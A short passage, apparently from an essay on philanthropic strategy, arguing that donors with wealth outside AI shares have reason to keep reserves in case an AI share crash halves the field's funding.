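A fourth possibility is that AI shares crash and the field's budget shrinks. If the budget halved, an extra dollar would do twice as much good as it does now, and slower AI progress might leave more time to use it. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares couldn't do much to help, because they would have lost money too. A donor with savings elsewhere therefore has a reason to keep some back for good organisations that lose their funding. She would need to decide in advance how large a fall would make her spend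 that money.
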